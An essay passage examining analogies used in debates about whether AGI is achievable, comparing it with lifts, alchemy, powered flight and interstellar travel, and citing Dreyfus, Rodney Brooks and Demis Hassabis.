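*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) criticises sceptics who treat the mistakes of current AI as evidence that AGI is absurd. It compares this to citing the faults of a dumbwaiter, a small hand-pulled lift that carries food between floors, as proof that nobody could ever build a high-speed lift for a skyscraper. The comparison is a good reply to that particular argument, because early versions of things that later worked were often bad.

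The existence of early versions isn't evidence that AGI will work, because many bad early versions of other things never improved. Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote that no evidence, argument or theorem showed an insurmountable hurdle between the programs of their day and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a speech by a fifteenth-century alchemist, who makes the same claim about turning any substance into any other. The alchemist would have been right that nobody had proved him wrong, but he would still have failed.

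The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with heavier-than-air flight, but he is more cautious than most people who use this comparison. He notes that most aircraft still carry a pilot, and expects people to stay involved in AI applications, at one level or another, for many decades. But people stay involved in flying aircraft and in using AI for different reasons, so we can't use the history of pilots to predict how long offices will need staff.

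Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, treats AGI as a step towards interstellar travel. According to Futurism's *Galaxy Brain*, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years and said that people would then travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, which he thought would begin in 2030. Futurism doubted this, and the energy figures support its doubts. AGI could design a better engine, find a cheaper way to make antimatter or run the mission without a crew, but it couldn't reduce the kinetic energy that a ship of a given mass has at a tenth of light speed.

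Popular stories distort both subjects in the same way. Centauri Dreams (2012) reports that the physicist and novelist Geoffrey Landis thinks people dismiss interstellar travel by reflex because fiction has made it look absurdly easy. Talking computers have been common in fiction for just as long. People who grew up with both may feel that they belong together, which may explain much of the comparison's appeal.

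The lift analogy supports neither side once it is extended beyond its original form. Steel lift cables become too heavy to be practical at about 500 metres because they have to hold up their own weight as well as the car. Engineers have since developed lighter carbon-fibre ropes that could roughly double that length. A lift to orbit would need a cable tens of thousands of kilometres long, and nobody can make a material strong enough. The only way to tell which of these three lifts people can build is to work out the load on the cable.
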